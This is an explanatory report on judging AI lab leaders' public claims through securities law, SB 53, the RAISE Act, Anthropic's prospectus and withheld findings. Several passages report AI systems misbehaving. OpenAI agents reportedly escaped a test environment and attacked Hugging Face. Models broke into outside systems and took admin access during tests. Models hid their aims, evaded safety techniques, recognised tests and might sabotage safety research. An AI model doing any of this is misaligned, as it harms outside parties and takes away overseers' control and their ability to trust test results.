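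Kubient, an advertising company that went public in 2020, told investors that its AI tool for detecting advertising fraud had done well in tests on real customers' data. The tests were invented, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes that the company had analysed "no actual data". The chief executive, Paul Roberts, had also used a sham deal to report about $1.3 million in revenue. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

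Presto Automation, a listed company, sold a system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC charged it with misleading investors about the system's speech recognition, according to the law firm Weil. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but people had to step in on the great majority of them. It had also described another company's technology as its own. Presto settled in January 2025 without paying a fine, in part because it was short of money.

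In each case, the government could check a claim about the present against the company's own records. None of these companies was a frontier lab, and Nate and Kubient allegedly had little working AI. A frontier lab's products do work, so a falsehood would more likely concern their reliability or how they behaved in a test. Such a falsehood is harder to prove, but frontier labs also keep much more detailed logs.

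### California's SB 53

Securities law doesn't protect a member of the public who owns no shares but would be hurt if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. California's SB 53 covers part of this gap, but its approach works only if companies' disclosures are honest. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes that approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving the state power to check.

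California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids some materially false or misleading statements by AI developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations may not make such statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For those developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

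SB 53 defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would usually fall outside SB 53.

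The ban is easier to break than Rule 10b-5. The state does not have to prove that there was an investor, a sale, a loss or an intent to deceive. The law exempts good-faith statements, but only if they are also reasonable. A chief executive who sincerely repeats a wrong test result is probably safe if competent staff ran the test. One who never asked for the results may be sincere but would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable.

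Legislators weakened the bill before it passed. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows that the fine applies only to large developers and that only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

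The ban could also discourage useful speech. SB 53 requires large developers to publish some information about catastrophic risk, but does not require their leaders to discuss it in interviews. A cautious lawyer could advise them to avoid the subject there. The good-faith exception should reduce this problem, since it protects a leader who admits to being unsure.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the National Law Review, its original version prohibited only *knowing* falsehoods in documents produced under the Act. The amended version is closer to California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it bans large developers from making materially misleading statements about their safety frameworks, with the same good-faith exception. A similar ban covers all frontier developers.

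| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who can sue | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that developers could start registering on November 10. A week later the attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes.

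### Enforcement so far

No one seems to have been fined under SB 53 yet. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own published safety framework.

In November, California sued OpenAI after hundreds of the company's agents got out of a test environment that July and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had misleadingly assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later, and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet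 decided whether the allegations are true.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can be based on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still be relevant. The Unfair Competition Law also helps the state because it requires no proof of intent, and courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $2,500 each. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one, for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants. A lab that has repeated the same assurance to millions of customers may therefore face more legal risk from consumer law than from SB 53.

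Others are using consumer law too. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits seek a court order, not damages, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that the attorney general of Texas sued Sam Altman personally as well as OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. SB 53 places its duties on the developer, so a leader worried about personal liability has more reason to think about consumer and securities law.

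### Three sample sentences

**"We will have AGI in two years."** AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It has no agreed definition, so the company could dispute whether the prediction had failed. Even a clear failure would not by itself prove fraud. An investor would need evidence that the speaker didn't believe the prediction, such as an email privately predicting ten years. If a listed company properly labelled the prediction as a forecast and gave good warnings, even that email might not be enough, because some courts protect such forecasts whatever the speaker believed.

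SB 53 would not normally apply either, because the sentence is not about catastrophic risk. The legal risk rises if the leader adds a factual claim that investors could check against the company's records, such as "our latest model already does the work of our best researchers".

**"Our model cannot do X"** is a very strong claim about the present. An error will rarely matter to investors if X is making slides. But if X is helping a novice make a biological weapon, SB 53 clearly covers the claim. It may also be material to investors, because a dangerous capability can lead to lawsuits or force the company to withdraw the model.

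Saying that a model "cannot do X" is risky mainly because of the word "cannot". Tests show only that the model failed under certain conditions, and a more skilful user may succeed. A leader would have serious difficulty defending the claim if staff had seen the model do X even once. The claim could also be a half-truth if the leader left out that the testers spent only an afternoon on the question. "Our tests found no sign that it can do X" is easier to defend, especially if the company publishes the tests.

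**"We have seen no serious incidents"** is probably the riskiest sentence for a frontier lab to say today, because it describes the past and a court can order the company to produce its logs. A lab could reply that "serious" means a critical safety incident under SB 53, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm but also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state considered the Hugging Face attack below the law's reporting threshold. So a lab could have had an incident of that size and still truthfully say it had none to report under SB 53.

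Without that qualification, the defence looks weak. Courts judge a statement by how a reasonable audience would understand it, and an ordinary listener would call a cyberattack by hundreds of agents serious. The legal meaning may also change. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting, though these are not yet law.

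The word "seen" is also a problem, because a lab with poor monitoring sees few incidents. Suppose a leader says this sincerely while the company's AI agents are attacking somebody without anyone at the lab noticing. An investor would struggle to prove fraud unless the leader had ignored warnings. If the incident bore on catastrophic risk, California could still argue under SB 53 that giving the assurance without adequate monitoring was unreasonable. Sincerity would not be a defence under the Unfair Competition Law.

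Forecasts carry the least legal risk because usually no record could show them to be false on the day the leader makes them. If a two-year forecast fails, an investor who sues has to reconstruct what the speaker believed when making it, and warnings and a vague definition often make the case harder. Legal risk therefore discourages false claims about tests and incidents far more than overconfident predictions, so a company's having good lawyers is not a reason for a forecaster to give its leader's AGI date extra weight.

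## What do share-offering documents say that speeches leave out?

A company that sells shares to the public for the first time must warn buyers, in the "risk factors" section of its prospectus, about anything material that could harm the business or its investors. A speaker can skip an awkward subject, but a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus may have to compensate buyers for their losses. Anthropic's prospectus, public since October 26, 2026, is the fullest example from a frontier lab.

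Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's share-offering document, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which builds rockets as well as AI, used 38 pages for its risk factors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012. But length is a poor measure of danger. Quantinuum had the second-longest risk section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, and hardly anyone considers its quantum computers a threat to humanity.

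### What Anthropic told investors to worry about

In the passage of its SEC filing that made headlines, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage at length.

A forecaster can learn more from the warnings that Anthropic may fail to detect problems in its own models. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research, according to passages in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could therefore sabotage the safety research meant to detect it. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes a related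 warning that a flaw in today's models could pass into their successors and compound "in ways that may be difficult to detect or remediate".

Anthropic also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims. It said its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Models can sometimes tell when somebody is testing them, so a new model that misbehaves less often in tests may be safer, or may just be better at recognising a test.

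Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders could therefore lose their entire investment because of one incident, and the victims might never receive full compensation.

Anthropic listed its executives' public statements as a risk. They "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures", it wrote, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. President Trump had attacked Amodei in a post the month before. Anthropic told investors that the consequences could include investigations and worse treatment in government contracts, but that it expected to keep speaking out. It also warned that what it says publicly about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as quoted in Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic's IPO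 filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*.

A warning in a prospectus protects the company from lawsuits by investors, while the same warning in an essay can anger politicians and help people suing over harm. This is a reason to take Amodei's public warnings somewhat more seriously than the equivalent paragraphs in the filing, even though false statements in the filing carry much higher penalties.

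### The filing beside Amodei's own words

Anthropic's prospectus describes the risk of extinction in softer terms than its chief executive does. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The prospectus's extinction warning gives no probability and presents the danger as a concern that various people have raised. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

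The prospectus is also vaguer than Amodei's September essay about swarms of AI agents. Amodei gave a timeframe of 6 to 12 months and an estimate of the damage. The corresponding risk factor has neither, only a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic was more specific about past incidents, disclosing that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that in one case a model found a password, gained administrator access, changed system settings and got into someone's personal information.

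Lawyers have good reason to cut numbers and dates from a share-offering document, because the legal safe harbor for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. The absence of Amodei's 10% to 25% estimate is therefore no sign that he has changed his mind.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote only that biological dangers "may soon follow". Anthropic was firmer in its prospectus, telling investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Amodei probably had a greater danger in mind than meaningful help, so the statements are compatible. Still, someone who read only the essay might think that the danger from these weapons was entirely in the future.

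The biggest differences concern AI that speeds up AI research, because Anthropic revised that part of the filing twice in two weeks. In June it had published *When AI builds itself*, a web page on how far its models had taken over their own development. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report, translated the new passages in the first amendment. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compared that amendment with the next one.

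| Date in 2026 | Where | What Anthropic or Amodei said |
|---|---|---|
| June | Company web page | AI cannot yet build its own successor: "We are not there yet" |
| September 12 | Amodei's essay | AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer |
| October 26 | Prospectus | Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic has already been late to notice one, and "may imminently meet" its threshold for acceleration |
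| November 9 | Test report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | "we have met this threshold" |

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. IT之家 equated this with recursive self-improvement, but on its June page Anthropic used that term only for a harder achievement, an AI designing and developing its successor entirely by itself. Anthropic could therefore meet the threshold in November without contradicting the June page.

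The November 10 statement is also partly a forecast. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is why the company could say it had met the threshold, even though it had reported a day earlier that its newest model had not.

Anthropic's admission of November 2 may matter more to a forecaster than the threshold. In October, the company had warned that it *might* notice an acceleration late, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Chief executives rarely volunteer such admissions in speeches. If a lab with all the data can be slow to notice its own research speeding up, outsiders will probably be slower, so their not seeing an acceleration is weak evidence that there isn't one.

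### Pacing, and what the prospectus left out

In his September essay, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters saw later that month, described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Anthropic had released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay, according to the Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

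Amodei's two positions are consistent, since he wants the whole industry to slow down together. But the prospectus is much plainer about the commercial side. Until there is an agreement or a law, investors should expect Anthropic to keep releasing models as fast as it judges it responsibly can.

It is less clear who could stop a release. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) examined the filing together with the company's safety policy. Anthropic decides case by case whether to delay or restrict a model. The chief executive and a safety officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust that elects most of its members must also approve. Sharma advises investors to ask how Anthropic would resolve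 a disagreement among these people, and whether the arrangement would survive a missed revenue target.

Anthropic's informal statements were more useful on safety spending than its filing. Reuters found no figure for it in the draft, but Anthropic had said earlier in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

Share-offering documents give little space to harm to people who own no shares, unless it could also cost the company money. Chakravorti found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills because of it. A prospectus is meant to warn investors, so the length of a warning depends on how much they could lose rather than on the harm to the world.

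### What the spending commitments reveal

In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune reported that month. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that level. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year, which Anthropic can pay only if its sales keep growing quickly or investors keep supplying money.

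Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, an act that is informative because it would do the actor too much harm if the implied claim were false. Mills reported that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other contracts and endanger Anthropic's access to computing power. Adding another paragraph of warnings costs a company almost nothing, but a management team that privately expected AI progress to stall would be reckless to sign contracts like these.

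The contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect demand to grow, but much weaker evidence about when they expect AI to surpass people. Someone who thinks AI will level off as an extremely useful office tool could sign the same contracts as someone who expects superintelligence in 2028. The executives are also mostly risking other people's money. Anthropic has acknowledged that it underestimated its computing needs before, so some of the spending may only be catching up with demand from existing customers.

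The headline figure for a contract can also overstate the commitment, as it did for Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. A forecaster should look for the part the company cannot cancel.

Other companies' filings can reveal a lab's plans before the lab does, as SpaceX's did with that deal. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found 999 documents in the SEC's database that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, months before its own prospectus was public. Searching other companies' filings should also work for OpenAI. Its draft prospectus is still confidential, but its suppliers and investors include several listed companies.

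### Do risk factors predict anything?

One objection is that lawyers write risk factors to prevent lawsuits. A company can get into trouble for omitting a danger but almost never for including an unlikely one, so it has reason to list everything. If Anthropic would have printed the extinction warning whether or not its leaders believed it, the warning is weak evidence of what they believe. Sceptics also suspect promotion, as IT之家 noted, because a warning that a company's models may soon improve themselves makes the models sound impressive.

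Investors still bought the shares, which closed their first day 17% above the offering price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). But a share price is a poor measure of extinction risk, because no investor could collect on a correct bet that humanity will end.

A comparison with SpaceX supports the objection. In 2024 Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% or 20%, which is close to Amodei's range. Yet when Anthropic filed, months after SpaceX had listed, Mills described it as the first company in modern history to give investors such extreme warnings. SpaceX's most striking disclosures about xAI were legal and regulatory. Two chief executives with similar stated beliefs therefore signed very different documents. This may be partly because AI is a smaller share of SpaceX's business, but a forecaster still can't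 infer a leader's views on extinction from whether the company's prospectus mentions it.

Accounting researchers have tested the broader claim that risk factors are empty, mostly by studying annual reports, where the SEC has required them since 2005. John Campbell and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, counted risk-related words in the first few years of these required disclosures. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the kinds they were most exposed to. Investors also used the disclosures in judging how risky a company was.

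Other results are less encouraging. Yang Bao and Anindya Datta used software to sort the warnings in annual reports into 30 types, and found that about two-thirds of the types had no detectable effect on how risky investors thought a company was (*Simultaneously Discovering and Quantifying Risk Types from Textual Risk Disclosures*, 2014). Anne Beatty and colleagues found that markets reacted less to unexpected warnings after the 2008 financial crisis than before it (*Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, 2019). This is what one would expect if companies had begun to pad their lists of warnings.

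Specific warnings are more informative. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu used a program to count names, places, dates and amounts in the risk factors. Share prices responded more strongly to annual reports with more of these details, and analysts were better at assessing the risk of the companies that supplied them. In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010), Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg separated language that resembled other prospectuses from language that was new. Companies with more new language set offering prices closer to what the market then paid.

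Changes in wording may carry the most information. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared each company's reports from 1995 to 2014 with its reports from a year earlier. They simulated buying shares in companies whose reports had changed little and betting against those whose reports had changed a lot. Using only the risk factors, they found that this strategy would have earned about 1.9% a month after adjusting for common sources of return. Big changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies. Investors hardly reacted when the reports came out, apparently because few compared the texts.

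These studies suggest giving more weight to specific or new statements in Anthropic's prospectus than to general ones. The extinction warning is general and conditional, so it should barely change a reader's estimate. A model's use of a discovered password is a specific event, and the change from "may imminently meet" to "have met" is specific and new. However, the studies measured share prices and business results, so they cannot show whether warnings about AI come true. *Lazy Prices* also compared reports a year apart, while Anthropic changed its wording within days, during an SEC review.

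During the review, SEC staff may have prompted the change by asking Anthropic to be more precise, or Anthropic may have volunteered it after learning something. The second would be better evidence that its research had sped up. The SEC normally publishes its letters to a company, and the company's replies, no sooner than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect, so Anthropic's could appear from mid-December 2026.

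## What is withheld as a trade secret or as dangerous knowledge?

A prospectus does not have to explain how a company makes its products, so Anthropic could tell investors that AI was speeding up its research without revealing the methods. Labs keep such methods secret partly because rivals would copy them and partly because some could help people do harm. Governments also restrict what labs can disclose. When a lab leader declines to discuss something, a forecaster would like to know which of these reasons applies.

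### What a rival could use

A training method is probably the most valuable thing a lab can keep secret. Suppose a lab discovers how to train an equally good model with half the computing power. A rival about to spend $2 billion on a training run could save $1 billion by learning the method, and might need only a few sentences to understand it. Even a list of failed ideas would save the rival time.

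A competitor that knows a model's size can better estimate what each answer costs to produce, and so how far the lab could cut its prices. It can use the lab's computing plans to guess how large the next model will be, and a supplier who knows how badly the lab needs chips can charge more for them. A competitor that knows the release date can schedule its own launch for the day before, and one that sees unreleased results can tell which lines of research are worth copying.

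Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals or leaks it, and a court can triple the damages if the theft was wilful and malicious. Prosecutors can also bring charges. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

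Trade secret law does not stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently, and it stops protecting a secret once the owner makes it public. A chief executive who explains a training trick on a podcast permanently gives up that protection, so lawyers have good reason to prefer vague statements, which can always be made more specific later.

Contracts can also keep a leader from revealing facts that the lab would otherwise publish. Labs rent computers, buy chips and license text from publishers, often on confidential terms.

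### How disclosure has changed

In 2020 OpenAI published the size of its GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model), the computing power used to train it and the mix of training data. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld all of this, along with the hardware and the training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and did not say which mattered more. It planned to share further details with some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh these reasons against the scientific value of openness. But Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told the news site The Verge the week the report came out that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, although he expected this to change.

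The best measure of what companies publish now is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

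The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and searched public documents when a company did not. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its score or disclose more, which raised scores by about ten points on average. If a contract forbids a company from disclosing something, the company can usually still earn the point by clearly explaining the obligation.

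| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |

The average score across all companies fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but this exaggerates the decline. The researchers made several indicators stricter, kept only 9 of the 100 unchanged, and scored a different set of companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Microsoft declined to take part. Anthropic commented on the researchers' draft but did not prepare its own report, which may have lowered its score.

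OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 chips of a certain type. For its next flagship model, it gave the chip type and total hours of use but not the number of chips.

Labs are most secretive about what goes into a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points in that part of the index. IBM scored all 34, and Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range that secrecy is mostly a company's own choice. That is true, but disclosure would hurt some companies more than others. IBM estimated that its model cost about $10 million in total, and its recipe is unlikely to help anyone overtake OpenAI. IBM's score shows that a company can publish these facts and stay in business, but not that a frontier lab could do so without much harm to its competitive position.

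The index also found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Test scores attract customers, while a published risk can help someone who later sues the company. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score is due to test questions appearing in the training data.

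The companies often gave broad reasons for withholding information. Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 indicators, that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive position. Google gave a more specific reason for not disclosing its training computation, saying that competitors could combine the figure with other facts to work out its approach and that "bad actors" could do the same to find weaknesses. In Google's account, the safety risk follows from the commercial one because both depend on someone reconstructing the model.

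### Information hazards

The usual vocabulary for the safety argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information. Several of his types of hazard fit AI well. The examples in the last column are new.

| Type | What makes it risky | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
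| Data hazard | Someone can use the specific data directly | A copy of a dangerous model's parameters |
| Idea hazard | The general idea is enough for a capable reader | News that a new kind of training works |
| Attention hazard | It points people to something already public | A lab's ranking of published attacks by how much they worry it |
| Enemy hazard | It makes an adversary stronger | Details of how a lab guards its models |
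| Intellectual property hazard | Another company gets the firm's knowledge | A training recipe |

Idea hazards are the hardest for a lab leader to avoid, because merely announcing a success can help others repeat it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the method secret. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model with similar results and published how it had trained it. DeepSeek's researchers may have developed their model anyway, but knowing that the approach worked must have made it easier to commit to.

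Hiding something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices a lab suppressing one topic may decide that it deserves more work.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers harm to anyone, including a company that loses business to a better-informed rival. A leader can therefore correctly call a training recipe an information hazard even if publishing it would probably hurt only the lab's profits. Bostrom set out only to catalogue these harms, not to weigh them against the benefits of publishing, so showing that a fact is hazardous doesn't by itself justify keeping it secret.

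### The cryptography statement of December 5, 2026

Cryptography is a good test of how labs handle dangerous knowledge, because Anthropic has recently both published and withheld findings about it. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The company said that neither finding affected systems in use, and disclosed that the HAWK work took its model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. In late November it published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newest standards.

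The next findings did concern systems in use, and the public first heard about them from the government. On December 2, three US cybersecurity bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. But the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Amazon, Apple, Google and five other companies backed the call the same day, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

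Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted a joint statement confirming that the discoveries were theirs. They disclosed that:

- their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed;
- the post-quantum standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are unaffected, and the public faces no immediate threat;
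- both companies would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of "several years out", and critical systems sooner.

They did not name the affected algorithms or explain how serious the weaknesses were in practice. They also said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines", and they set no date for releasing any of this.

The US government learned of the discovery first, and the companies consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Some others learned more than the public did. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that his company had been briefed, called the matter "a big deal" and said he could not yet give all the details. British officials also confirmed that the discovery was real, and they too saw no immediate threat.

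### What outsiders could still infer

The labs' change of schedule is good evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, but weaker evidence about how soon anyone could exploit them. Engineers have to find and replace encryption throughout a company's systems, and a lab short of engineers would not squeeze several years of this work into a few months for weaknesses it thought unimportant. The labs had other reasons to act, though. The government had just asked everyone to hurry, the two companies behind the warning would have looked odd taking their time, and quantum computers were already a reason to switch. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, read the statement as strongly suggesting that no "cryptography apocalypse" was imminent.

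The recommended remedy roughly indicates where the problem lies. NIST's post-quantum standards replace public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on secret keys and to sign messages. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key cryptography, was affected. But according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that a standard form of RSA had not been broken. An outsider could reasonably conclude that older public-key systems need replacing, and most defenders can act on that without knowing how to attack one.

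A forecaster may care more about what the statement implies about AI. Researchers at two labs, using unreleased models, found flaws in mathematics that human experts had studied for decades, and the US and British governments confirmed that the findings had some substance. This is much better evidence of unreleased capability than a chief executive calling internal results astonishing in an interview. It does not show how much the human researchers contributed or how much computing power the work took. Anthropic gave comparable figures for HAWK in July, but neither lab gave them in December.

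If two labs separately found such weaknesses within months of each other, a third could probably find them too, and the companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their silence can give defenders some time, but probably not many years.

### When the government wants silence

Government officials can limit what a lab leader says even when the lab would be willing to talk. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal publication Lawfare in October, the Commerce Department also used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release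 of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A delayed or restricted launch may therefore reflect a government decision that the lab's leaders are not free to explain.

The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still keeping the details of its AI testing framework secret in early November. Outsiders therefore do not know what the government tests for or what counts as a good result. If a chief executive says that officials examined a model and raised no objection, listeners cannot tell whether the officials tested it rigorously for a month or spent only an afternoon on it.

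Export controls can restrict conversation as well as sales. US rules treat sharing controlled technology with most foreign citizens as an export, even inside the United States. The rules generally don't cover technology that has already been published. A lab leader may therefore face more legal trouble for a private technical briefing than for a public essay, although officials can still press a company not to publish.

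Governments have mixed motives too. The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that other countries have not yet fixed. Its public call for a faster switch is evidence that the agency put defence first in December. But nobody outside the discussions can tell whether the companies or the government proposed each omission from the joint statement.

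### One silence, several uses

In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) discusses this alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts to reassure governments about safety while persuading investors that their businesses were growing fast. Limiting access to the model's hacking abilities is sensible if they are as strong as OpenAI says. The limits also advertise the model's power, and a lab preparing to list its shares has a strong reason to avoid causing a disaster.

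The missing dates in the cryptography statement are a less obvious example. One argument for withholding them is safety, since an adversary who knew how long the work took could judge whether to attempt it. But the dates would also show how good the unreleased models were at a given time, which rivals would like to know, and whether Anthropic had made its discovery before it sold shares to the public in November. The discovery may not have been material to investors, and Anthropic may have had nothing to hide, but omitting the dates still protects it from some awkward questions.

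Motives are therefore hard to sort into good and bad, but a forecaster can ask whether the lab would have behaved differently if only one of the reasons had applied.

### Telling safety from profit

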